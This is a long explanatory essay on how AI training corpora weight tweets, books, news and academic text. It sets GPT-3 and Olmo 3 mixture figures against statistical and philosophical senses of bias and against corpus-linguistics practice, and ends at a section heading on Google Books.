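# Can a sample of text be unbiased? Weighting tweets, books, newspapers and journals in AI training data

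## How text sources are combined to train a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of writing that its developer assembles. The developer may have tweets, novels, newspaper articles, scientific papers and billions of web pages available, and must decide how much of each to use in training.

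Can any mixture of text sources be neutral, favouring no standpoint and depending on nobody's preferences, or does every corpus reflect the choices of whoever assembled it?

### Tokens, training stages and mixture weights

Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software that splits the text might keep "paper" whole but cut "unbelievably" into three tokens. Punctuation marks and fragments of computer code also become tokens.

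Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this throughout the text. In post-training, which follows, the developer uses far less text to teach the model to answer questions and behave in a chosen way. For Olmo 3, an open model discussed below, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and post-training at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to one.

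A source's mixture weight is its share of the tokens that the model sees in training. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture as a list of weights, one per source, none of them negative and all adding up to one. Each weight is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from that source. A small source can therefore have a large weight, in which case training passes through it several times. If a source holds N tokens and has weight w, and training runs for D tokens in all, then on average the model sees each token of that source

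w × D / N

times. This quantity matters more than the weight alone, because it shows how much a single sentence from one source counts against a single sentence from another.

The simplest ways of setting the weights need no experiments. Under proportional sampling, which Chen and colleagues describe as a common default in large-scale training, each source is weighted in proportion to its size, so every token appears equally often in training. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight. Temperature-based sampling lies between the two. The developer raises each source's proportional share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. When T is 1, the mixture is proportional, and as T grows, it approaches uniform. Several developers of multilingual models have used values between 1.43 and 3.33. Developers also tend to give extra weight to sources with a reputation for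 quality, typically Wikipedia.

### GPT-3's mixture in numbers

OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on a mixture of five text sources, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) lists in full in one table.

The largest source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by an automated program. Brown and colleagues took 41 monthly batches from 2016 to 2019, totalling 45 terabytes of compressed text, and ran them through a quality filter, a program that selects which documents to keep. About 570 gigabytes remained, a little over 1%. The second source, WebText2, consists of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. According to eCampusOntario, a Canadian non-profit that hosts open textbooks, each link needed at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. Brown and colleagues describe the next two sources, Books1 and Books2,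 only as "two internet-based books corpora". OpenAI has not released either, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes. The last source is English-language Wikipedia.

The table below lists the published size and weight of each source. It also shows the weight each source would have had under proportional sampling and the number of times the model was trained on each token over the 300 billion tokens of training, both calculated from the published figures.

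| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Proportional weight | Actual weight | Times seen, from size and weight | Times seen, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 4% | 22% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 |

(The actual weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

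The web crawl supplied 60% of the 300 billion training tokens, or 180 billion. It contained 410 billion tokens after filtering, so each appeared 0.44 times on average, and more than half of them were not used. Wikipedia supplied 3%, or 9 billion tokens, but contained only 3 billion, so each appeared three times. A Wikipedia token therefore counted roughly seven times as much as a web token (3.0 / 0.44 = 6.8).

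The published figure of 3.4 passes for Wikipedia would push the ratio closer to eight. Rounding can explain the difference, since "3%" and "3 billion" are both coarse numbers. It cannot explain the row for WebText2, where 22% of 300 billion is 66 billion, or 3.5 times the 19 billion tokens in the source. No values that round to 22% and 19 billion would give the published 2.9, so one of the numbers in that row is probably wrong. Whichever figure is right, a token from a page that Reddit users had recommended counted between six and eight times as much as one from the general crawl.

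The two book collections had the same weight, although Books2 was nearly five times the size of Books1, so a sentence in Books1 counted nearly five times as much as one in Books2. Without access to the books, outsiders cannot check whether the extra weight was justified.

Brown and colleagues write that they intentionally did not weight the datasets in proportion to their size, and that "datasets we view as higher-quality are sampled more frequently". They acknowledge that this leads to a small amount of overfitting, in which a model that sees the same passages repeatedly starts to memorize them at the expense of learning more general patterns.

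Other sampling rules would have produced a different mix from the same texts and the same length of training. Uniform sampling would have given each source 20%, and the model would have gone through Wikipedia twenty times. Temperature-based sampling with T = 2 would have given 54% to the web crawl, 20% to Books2, 12% to WebText2, 9% to Books1 and 5% to Wikipedia.

### The mixture of a recent open model

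GPT-3 is now an old model, and its corpus was small by later standards. The best recent example of a mixture with published figures is that of Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released with its training data in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, lists the contents of the pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, source by source. It also gives the size of the pool from which the institute drew each source, so dividing the amount in the mix by the size of the pool again gives the number of passes.

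| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | In the mix (billion tokens) | Weight | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 137 | 409 | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 | 152 | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

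The arXiv, listed in the fifth row, is a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before journal review and sometimes without ever submitting them to a journal. The institute included these papers mainly because they preserve mathematical notation in its original typesetting code.

Most of the work went into the web pages. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, adult content, very short and very long pages, and anything a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion. The institute then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score. It could repeat pages from the best bands up to seven times and leave out the worst, so the average of 0.55 in the table combines very different rates for different bands.

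To find the weights, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. It also limited how often any source could repeat. The resulting mixture gives heavy weight to science, mathematics and software, both among the sources and among the topics within the web pages.

Wikipedia's weight fell from 3% in GPT-3's training data to 0.04% in Dolma 3 Mix, partly because training corpora have grown much faster than the encyclopedia. The weight per token has dropped too. A Wikipedia token counted about seven times as much as the average web token in GPT-3, but counts only about 1.2 times as much in Dolma 3 Mix. A token from a web page in the top quality band can now count ten times as much as one from Wikipedia.

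The table has no row for social media, books or the press. Tweets, novels and newspaper articles enter Dolma 3 Mix to the extent that the web crawl picked them up and the filters let them through, and they are counted within the web crawl's 76%. The next stage, which the institute calls midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens and has a named social media source, Reddit. Well over half of these tokens are synthetic, meaning that another AI model generated or rewrote the text. Discussions from academically relevant sections of Reddit, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned into multiple-choice questions, account for 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens.

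Smaller research projects sometimes set the share of each type of source directly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used a mixture of about 60 billion tokens for a set of experiments on models of up to 2.5 billion parameters. The mixture was 40.2% general web text, 11.9% Reddit, 8.8% news, 8.1% books, 6.0% Wikipedia and 3.5% academic papers. The remaining fifth or so was mathematics, instruction data and web text related to Wikipedia. Reddit therefore supplied more than three times as many tokens as academic papers. In Dolma 3 Mix, by contrast, academic documents are the largest source after the web crawl.

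### What the leading companies disclose

Figures as detailed as these are rare. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the official documents for 41 model releases from 17 families, in a search that ran until the end of August 2026. Developers adequately reported the size of the pretraining data for 37 of the releases, but the kinds of text in it for only three. All three came from the 14 most open projects, which also release code and data or enough information to reproduce them. The developers of the other 27 let anyone download the finished model but share little about how they made it. The standard for adequate reporting was strict, and a developer could publish partial figures and still fail it.

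Later releases do not reliably give more detail. For its first Llama model, Meta named the sources of the training text and gave the proportion of each. Islam and Zaman show that the reports on later Llama models give broader descriptions or proportions for general categories. The Llama 3.1 report did, however, explain more about how Meta processed the text.

That audit leaves out models that companies offer only as a service, which include most of the strongest ones. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers, covering both kinds of model, on 100 indicators of openness. Training data was one of the subjects on which the developers disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be due to new indicators and the addition of several companies, but most of the companies scored in both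 years also fell, Meta by 29 points and OpenAI by 14.

European Union law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The two best-known American developers have both filed one for recent models. The official form offers three size bands for text, and both companies chose the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names a single public dataset, Common Crawl, and describes the rest by type, such as general web content, reference materials, technical documentation and source code.

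Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl, mentions datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, and adds that a portion of the corpus, of unstated size, comes from "acquired physical texts". Neither document gives mixture weights, so a reader cannot work out from them whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 was trained on more novels than newspaper articles, or how often either kind of text was used in training.

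## What "unbiased" means when said of a sample

"Unbiased" has several meanings, and a corpus can fit one without fitting the others. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its mixture weights, readers would learn how much of the corpus was novels and how much was news, but they still could not say whether it was unbiased. Statisticians call a procedure unbiased if it gives the right answer on average, while in everyday speech an unbiased person is someone who does not take sides. The philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias more generally as a departure from a norm, and in machine learning the word also refers to a preference that every learner needs.

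### Statistical bias

Statisticians start with a target population, the whole body of people or texts they want to know about, and a quantity in it, such as the share of documents that mention an election. They rarely have access to the whole population. Instead they work from a sampling frame, an actual list such as a national bibliography or a telephone book, and draw their sample from that. If θ is the true value in the population and θ̂ is the estimate from the sample, then

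bias = E(θ̂) − θ

where E(θ̂) is the average of the estimate over all the samples that the procedure could have produced. The procedure is unbiased, for that quantity in that population, when the difference is zero.

A sample can be unbiased even if some items are more likely to be selected than others. An item's inclusion probability, written π, is the probability that it ends up in the sample. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how early statisticians treated equal probabilities as the mark of a proper random sample, while modern theory allows unequal ones. The statistician only needs to know the probabilities so that she can correct for them.

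Take a collection of 10,000 documents, from which a researcher draws 200 blog posts and 200 news articles at random.

| | Blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, mention the election | 800 | 1,200 |
| In the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inclusion probability | 1/40 | 1/10 |
| Expected mentions in the sample | 20 | 120 |

Of the 10,000 documents in the whole collection, 2,000 mention the election, or 20%. In the sample, 140 out of 400 are expected to mention it, or 35%, because news articles were four times as likely to be selected as blog posts. To correct this, the researcher divides each document's contribution by its inclusion probability. Each blog post then stands for 40 documents and each article for 10, which gives 20 × 40 + 120 × 10 = 2,000 documents that mention the election, the true number.

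This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If y is an item's value (here 1 if it mentions the election and 0 if not) and π is its probability of entering the sample, the estimated total is the sum of y/π over the sample. Each item in the population contributes y/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × y/π = y. Adding these averages over the population gives the true total, so the estimator is unbiased.

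The same arithmetic would work on a training corpus with published weights. A Wikipedia token counted about seven times as much as a web token in GPT-3's training, and anyone could recover the original proportions of the five sources by dividing by each source's sampling rate. But division can't correct for text that was never in any of the sources, because its inclusion probability is zero.

Gaps of this kind do not shrink as the sample grows. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million people about the coming presidential election and got 2.4 million replies. It predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%, but Roosevelt won by 62% to 38% (Zhao 2020, *Sample representation in the social sciences*). The usual explanation is that the magazine took its names from sources such as car registrations and telephone books, which left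 out poorer voters. Another is that the people who replied differed from those who did not. A margin of error would not have reflected either problem, because it measures only sampling error, which comes from chance in who is selected. *Representation*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, points out that the poll had no sampling error, since the magazine tried to contact everyone on its list.

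More data can make a sample less representative. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) examines a 1998 Dutch survey whose response rate rose from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two. According to official registers, 15.0% of the full sample had at least one parent born abroad, but the share among respondents was 12.9% after the first month and 12.5% after the second. The extra month mostly brought in more of the people who were already over-represented.

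Being unbiased is also a property of the sampling procedure, so any single sample can still differ from the population by chance. This is a concern for surveys of a few thousand people, and researchers often reweight the results afterwards. In one American health survey that Zhao discusses, men made up 47.5% of the core sample but 49.1% of the population, so the researchers gave men's answers slightly more weight. They also adjusted for age, marital status, race, education, region and how urban the area was. A similar German survey adjusted for fewer characteristics, and an Australian one made no such adjustment. Zhao finds that the researchers who did adjust gave very little reason for the characteristics they chose. With billions of documents, chance differences hardly matter, but omissions from the sampling frame matter as much as they do in a small sample.

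### Partiality

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) quotes the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which defines bias as partiality, "an inclination or predisposition for or against something". A sample of text is partial in a dispute if its composition favours one side, as when a collection of reports on a strike comes entirely from newspapers owned by the employer.

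Partiality and statistical bias are independent. If 90% of all articles about a strike support the employer, then a random sample of them is statistically unbiased, and about 90% of the sample supports the employer. An editor who instead picks equal numbers of articles from each side removes the partiality but makes the sample statistically biased.

To call a collection of text partial, we have to say which dispute we mean, because a collection that is one-sided about a strike may be even-handed about religion. We also have to say what even-handed treatment would be. Giving each side equal space, space in proportion to its number of supporters, or space in proportion to the strength of its evidence would produce three different collections. Few people would want a medical collection to give equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism.

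Resnik also gives a formula, which applies to whoever or whatever makes the decision. It compares the probabilities of a system's possible outputs after it has seen the input, P(o|a), with the probabilities before, P(o):

B = 1 / D( P(o|a) ‖ P(o) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A judge who gives the same verdict whatever the evidence has a divergence of zero and so an infinite bias. Resnik adds that predispositions in this sense are everywhere and often useful. The real question, according to Resnik, is which ones are harmful, and answering it requires a norm.

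### Departure from a norm

Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) looks for what biased coins, referees, samples and beliefs have in common. His answer, as Kishore (2024) quotes it in the review *Thomas Kelly. Bias*, is that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands heads half the time, and a biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality. Kelly calls only the referee's kind of bias pejorative, since nobody blames a coin. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing any non-pejorative sense.

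Other critics think the definition is too broad. *Bias*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a hypothetical basketball referee who always blames the attacking player for a certain kind of collision, even when the defender caused it, and does so equally for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly raises the similar case of someone who makes systematic mistakes in long division. He replies that he is offering an explication, a definition that captures what is theoretically important about a concept and may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer does not think errors of logic are marginal cases, and this criticism of the definition seems right to me.

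But in each of these cases, something departs from a norm without being biased. Only a case of bias without any norm would show that a sample can be biased by no standard at all, and none of these is such a case.

A norm can apply to how someone collects a sample or to the sample itself. A review in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a poll confined to one city that, unknown to the pollster, perfectly matches the population of the United States. Such a poll has an unbiased outcome despite its biased process.

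Obeying one norm can also mean breaking another, as Kishore notes, citing Kelly. Resnik observes that in large bodies of English text, "nurse" occurs far more often in sentences with "she" or "her". Someone who wants a corpus to be faithful to English as people write it would keep that pattern, while someone who wants it to avoid gender stereotypes would call the pattern itself the bias. Each can sincerely accuse the other of wanting a biased corpus.

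In *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*, Poibeau concludes from disagreements like this that the norm needed to remove bias from a model does not exist. That goes further than Kelly's account. A judgement of bias can depend on a norm without the norm being arbitrary, and Kelly holds that some norms are genuine and more than conventions. In Kishore's example, a driver cancels every booking from a black woman, and his own preferences do not determine whether he is biased.

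### Inductive bias

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner without bias could not generalize. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples the learner has seen.

Suppose a program has to learn which documents are news from three yes-or-no facts: whether the document has a date, names a place and quotes somebody. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of document. A rule labels each kind "news" or "not news", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the program is given the correct labels for five kinds, eight rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the other three. For each of those three kinds, four of the remaining rules give "news" and four give "not news". A program that treats those eight rules as equally likely can only guess. To do better, it must favour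 some rules over others, such as simpler ones.

The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* makes the same point about every effective learning algorithm. A learner without inductive bias is defective, but this bias is a property of the learner, not the corpus. The fact that all learning needs bias therefore doesn't answer a complaint about a corpus, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Mitchell's argument has no bearing on whether a model should be trained on more tweets than novels.

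### A random draw from all tweets

Leaving inductive bias aside, "this corpus is unbiased" is incomplete without a reference point, just as "Leeds is north" is. We have to specify a population and a quantity for statistical bias, a dispute for partiality, and a norm for departure from a norm. People tend not to notice the omission when the sampling looks fair, especially when every tweet has the same chance of being drawn.

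Imagine a country of 100 adults and a proposed new tax. Every tweet is about the tax and gives its author's honest opinion.

| | Adults | Tweets per week, each | Adults in favour | Tweets in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 2 | 41 | 2 | 82 |
| Light users | 18 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Never tweet | 80 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | 87 |

Of the 100 tweets the country produces each week, 87 express support, so a random sample of them will show 87% support on average. This is the correct figure for tweets, but it is 57 points above the 30% support among adults.

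A researcher who knows how often each account posts can reweight the sample, giving each tweet a weight of one divided by that number, so that each account counts once. The average estimate then falls to 7 out of 20, or 35%, which is the true figure for people who tweet. She cannot reach 30% by weighting the tweets alone, because the other 80 adults had no chance of appearing in the sample.

The numbers are invented and extreme, but the mismatch between users and the public is real. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, cite a 2011 study by Mislove and colleagues, which found that Twitter's American users did not match the US population in geography, gender, or race and ethnicity. The platform's users have probably changed a good deal since then.

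### "Representative" samples

People who want to avoid the word "unbiased" often say "representative." In a series of papers that began in 1979, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied what authors meant by "representative" in scientific and everyday writing. Schouten and colleagues count nine interpretations in the 1979 papers. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard set out six of them, which the table below applies to newspapers.

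| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| General praise for the data, without a reason | "A representative collection of the modern press" |
| Absence of selective forces | A random draw from a complete list of the year's articles |
| A miniature of the population | 30% sport in the sample, if 30% of all articles are about sport |
| A typical or ideal case | One ordinary local paper that stands for the rest |
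| Coverage | At least one paper from every region, however small |
| A method that the author specifies later | "A representative sample (see the appendix)" |

A sample that covers a wide range of writing can be quite different from one that keeps each kind in proportion. A sample built for coverage may give a tiny region's only newspaper as much room as the whole national press, which would make the proportions wrong. Lancaster University's *Sampling and Representativeness*, a teaching page for linguists, recommends both a broad range of authors and genres and an accurate picture of proportions. A corpus can have some of both, but its builder has to decide how much room to give rare kinds of writing.

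Chasalow and Levy explain that nobody can build a sample that matches its population in every respect, because there are too many characteristics to check and the sample would also have to match every combination of them. A sample can therefore resemble its population only in some chosen respects, and the word "representative" doesn't specify which. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* makes this objection to a definition from a dictionary of epidemiology, which mentions similarity in "personal characteristics" but not which ones.

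Even the stricter meanings need such a list in practice. Schouten and colleagues measured the absence of selective forces with a score, R = 1 − 2S, where S is the standard deviation of people's probabilities of responding to a survey. If everyone is equally likely to respond, S is zero and R is 1. Nobody can observe an individual's probability of responding, so the researchers estimated it from characteristics they knew, in one case region, age and ethnic background. A high score in that case means that response varied little with those three characteristics, but it could still have varied with others.

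Calling a sample "representative" reassures readers more than it informs them, because it suggests that somebody has compared the sample with the population, and often nobody has. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that the documentation for one dataset, made up of questions drawn from long Wikipedia passages, called it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" without giving any argument. Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper shaped modern sampling theory, avoided the problem by applying the word to methods instead of samples. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* reports that the survey statistician Leslie Kish thought it was "a term easier to avoid".

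Kish asked researchers to define a population by its content, units, extent and time. For a corpus, the population might be newspaper articles published in Britain in 2025, counted one by one, or everything British adults read in 2025, counted by the hour. Once the developer has specified all four, whether a sampling procedure is unbiased for a given quantity is a question of fact that doesn't depend on the developer's preferences. But sampling theory gives no reason to choose the articles over the hours of reading, or to count documents rather than words, writers or readers.

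## What to count: documents, words, writers or readers

Changing the unit of counting can turn a majority into a minority, even if the texts stay the same. For example, a small town might be arguing about whether to build a bypass. In one year its residents write posts, books, news articles and journal articles, and nobody writes more than one kind of text.

| | Documents | Words in each | Writers | Readers of each | In favour of the bypass |
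|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 20 | 200 | 10 | 30% |
| Books | 10 | 80,000 | 10 | 50 | 40% |
| News articles | 1,000 | 600 | 20 | 400 | 60% |
| Journal articles | 100 | 6,000 | 300 | 5 | 90% |

For simplicity, we assume that the level of support in the last column applies to the writers and words of each kind of text as well as to the documents. The next table shows each kind's share of the town's writing under four units of counting. The number of words read is the number of documents times the words in each times the readers of each. For news articles, that is 1,000 × 600 × 400 = 240 million, out of 285 million for the whole town.

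| | By documents | By words | By writers | By words read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 90% | 9% | 38% | 1% |
| Books | 0.1% | 36% | 2% | 14% |
| News articles | 9% | 27% | 4% | 84% |
| Journal articles | 1% | 27% | 57% | 1% |
| **Support for the bypass** | **33%** | **58%** | **65%** | **57%** |

(Some columns do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

The bottom row averages the four levels of support, weighted by the shares above it. For documents, that is 0.900 × 30 + 0.001 × 40 + 0.090 × 60 + 0.009 × 90, or about 33%.

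A researcher who counts documents finds that the town opposes the bypass by two to one, while one who counts writers finds it almost two to one in favour, and both counts are accurate and complete. The counts by words and by words read nearly agree, but only by coincidence. If 10% of journal articles supported the bypass instead of 90%, support would drop to 36% by words but stay at 56% by words read, because hardly anyone reads the journals.

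Production weighting counts text by how much of it people write, whether in documents, words or writers. Reception weighting counts it by how much of it people read or hear. Proportional sampling is production weighting by words, which is a choice even though it can look like none. In this town, it would give more than a third of the corpus to ten authors, who make up 2% of everyone who wrote anything.

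Removing duplicates, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, also changes the count. An article reprinted on fifty sites would count about as much as one published on a single site, although the reprinted article probably reached many more people.

### How the first corpora set their proportions

Linguists faced this choice long before anyone trained a large language model. In the early 1960s, W. Nelson Francis and Henry Kucera of Brown University compiled the Brown corpus, a computer-readable sample of American prose printed in 1961. It has 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each, just over a million words in all.

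Francis and Kucera (1964) explain in *Manual of Information* how the proportions were chosen. In February 1963 six specialists met at Brown and drew up a list of categories. Each independently suggested how many extracts every category should have, and the averages became the plan, with a few later changes. Learned and scientific writing got 80 extracts, detective fiction 24 and science fiction 6. Only the finer subdivisions were based on how much was actually published that year, where figures were available.

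Francis and Kucera then used a table of random numbers to pick the publications within each category and the page on which each extract would start. Their sampling frame was mostly the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, but for some of the popular magazines they used one of the largest second-hand magazine shops in New York.

The Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus (LOB), a British counterpart to Brown, followed in 1978. It copied Brown's categories and, with small changes, the number of extracts in each, so the six opinions of 1963 also determined how much British fiction and journalism it contained. Its builders had better sampling frames: the British National Bibliography for books and Willing's Press Guide for newspapers and magazines.

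Sampling from a good frame still required judgement. Johansson, Leech and Goodluck (1978), in *Manual of Information to Accompany the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen Corpus of British English*, explain that the press guide listed a great many minor magazines and news-sheets, many of which no library held. A purely random draw would have missed many important periodicals, so the team favoured the major titles and in one or two cases deliberately included an influential one. It also weighted national newspapers over regional ones by 60 to 40, on the grounds that they had larger circulations and more influence on national life.

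The balance between daily and Sunday papers can depend heavily on the unit counted. National dailies sold about 97 million copies a week and national Sundays about 26 million, so dailies had 79% of weekly circulation. But if we compare a single day's sales of each, dailies had only 38%, with 16 million copies against the Sundays' 26 million. The team gave dailies three quarters of the space, slightly less than their weekly share, and Johansson and colleagues cite the single-day figures to justify the difference.

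Johansson and colleagues concede that their corpus is "not representative in a strict statistical sense". They also think it an illusion that a million words drawn purely at random would be ideal, because it matters who reads a text as well as whether somebody printed it. In their view, random selection has the more modest purpose of keeping the builders' personal taste out of the choice of individual texts. It seems to have done that for both corpora, but it had no influence on how many of those texts would be sermons or westerns.

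### Production and reception in the British National Corpus

Atkins, Clear and Ostler write in a 1992 article, excerpted in the textbook unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, that language has no obvious unit to sample, since one could equally well draw words, sentences or whole texts. A corpus builder must also choose between representing the language people produce and the language they receive. Weighting by reception gives "tremendous weight to a tiny proportion of the writers and speakers", and most linguists would deny that tabloid newspapers show how any ordinary person writes. Weighting by production requires letters, notes and private conversations, which nobody can collect in anything near their true quantity. Atkins, Clear and Ostler advise builders to consider both, and add that "all samples are biased in some way".

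The British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of about 100 million words from the early 1990s, followed this advice. The *BNC User Reference Guide* (2007) explains why. A catalogue of new books is a guide to what is published, but many of the books in it are hardly read. Sales figures are a guide to what people read, but a few titles sell in huge numbers, so a corpus in strict proportion to sales would have contained a narrow range of writing.

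The builders compromised. They chose about half of the books at random from a 1992 list of books in print. For the other half they used signs of a wide readership:

- bestseller lists for 1987 to 1993, mainly from the trade magazine *The Bookseller*
- winners and shortlists of literary prizes
- the hundred books, and the hundred children's books, that public libraries lent most often in each of those years
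- the short-loan shelves of seven university libraries, which hold the books that students need for their courses

The builders took no more than 120,000 words from any author and did not admit a bestseller if its category was already full. Popularity therefore influenced which novels went in, but not how much fiction the corpus would contain. The builders set a target of 25% for imaginative writing, citing "the influential cultural role of literature and creative writing", although they knew from the catalogues that its share of published output was well below that. Imaginative writing made up about 19% of the written words in the finished corpus.

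The decision is easy to assess because they were open about it. The case for extra fiction rests on a view about the value of literature, which can't be derived from a count of documents, words or readers. Someone who thought religious or legal writing had more influence on British life could have made the same kind of argument for including more of that.

### Range instead of proportion

Douglas Biber, an American linguist, argued in *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993) that a sample is representative to the extent that it "includes the full range of variability in a population", and that a corpus should not try to match the proportions in which people produce different kinds of language. He estimated that a proportional corpus would be about 90% conversation and 3% letters and notes. Newspapers, fiction, academic prose, lectures and everything else would make up the remaining 7%,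 even though they contain most of the variety in the language.

Biber proposed instead that every category get a minimum number of extracts, and that categories whose texts vary more get additional ones. If sermons differed from one another more than weather reports do, a corpus would need more sermons than weather reports, even if people wrote more weather reports.

Mark Davies's Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA) achieves breadth more simply. It has about 20 million words for each year from 1990 onwards, divided roughly equally among broadcast speech, fiction, popular magazines, newspapers and academic journals, so linguists can compare genres or years using samples of similar size. Developers of language models call this equal division uniform sampling.

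In the invented town, giving each category an equal share would put support for the bypass at 55%. But the result depends on how the builder defines the categories. If she divided the journal articles into science and humanities, academic writing would have two of the five shares instead of one of four, and support would rise to 62% even though the texts were the same.

The Hungarian linguist Tamás Váradi thought that the proportions in corpora like these had no statistical basis. In *Corpus Linguistics*, he gives the example of humour, which supplied 9 of the Brown corpus's 500 extracts, or 1.8%. For the corpus to be a proportional sample, humour would have to make up 1.8% of everything Americans wrote that year. Nobody knows whether it did. Finding out would require a sample, which could only be checked against the same unknown proportions.

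Váradi is harder on Biber, who defended giving extra weight to books, newspapers and news broadcasts by saying they are more influential than their numbers indicate. Biber offered no way to measure influence, so Váradi thinks this weighting lets the corpus builder's own judgements into what is supposed to be hard evidence about language. Selecting the individual texts at random then does little good, and he compares it to looking for a lost key where the light is. He also objects to Biber's use of "representative", which statisticians and the public already understand in another sense.

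Váradi himself suggests sampling people. A census records how many people there are of each age, sex and level of schooling, so a researcher can assemble a group that matches the population in those respects and collect everything its members say and write. This avoids the circularity and gives a sound sample of the language people produce. But Biber knew that such a corpus was possible and did not want one, because it would consist almost entirely of conversation. Váradi is right that "balanced" corpora do not reproduce any known proportions, but he does not show that linguists ought to study language in the proportions in which people produce it.

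Later corpus builders mostly avoided the argument by copying earlier designs. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a unit from the same textbook, calls any claim of balance "largely an act of faith" and says that builders tend to adopt an existing corpus's model and assume it will bring balance. The American, Korean, Polish and Russian national corpora all followed the BNC's model.

Geoffrey Leech, who had helped to build LOB, tried to answer both Biber and Váradi in *New Resources, or Just Better Old Ones?* (2007). He proposed counting "atomic communicative events", each of which is one person receiving one text. A conversation between two people has one listener at a time, while a radio programme with a million listeners counts as a million events and should be far more likely to be selected. A text's influence is then the size of its audience, which can in principle be measured.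 Leech admitted that nobody has audience figures for most texts, but he thought corpus builders could estimate them and treat representativeness as a matter of degree.

If each reading of a text counts as one event, whether the text is a whole book or a 20-word post, the town has 501,000 events. News articles account for 80% of them, posts for 20%, and books and journal articles for 0.1% each, which puts support for the bypass at 54%. If the builder picked texts in proportion to how often they were read but included each one in full, longer texts would again count for more, and support would return to 57%.

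Leech's rule improves on a vague idea of importance by replacing it with a number. That number is based on the audience, though, and many linguists would rather base it on the speakers. *Corpora and Representativeness* (Raineri and Debras, 2019) introduces a collection of papers in which the authors who address the question all lean towards production. One argues that published writing contains a lot of deliberately unusual language, which readers recognise as unusual and do not adopt. Another wants to prevent a few individuals from dominating the corpus.

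These linguists were also building corpora to compare kinds of text. Someone who compares sermons with sports reports needs enough of each, but it doesn't matter whether sermons make up 3% or 30% of the corpus. A language model learns from the whole corpus, so those shares can affect the result. Biber's case for putting range ahead of proportion is therefore weaker for training data than it was for linguistics.

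### Google Books and the survival of texts

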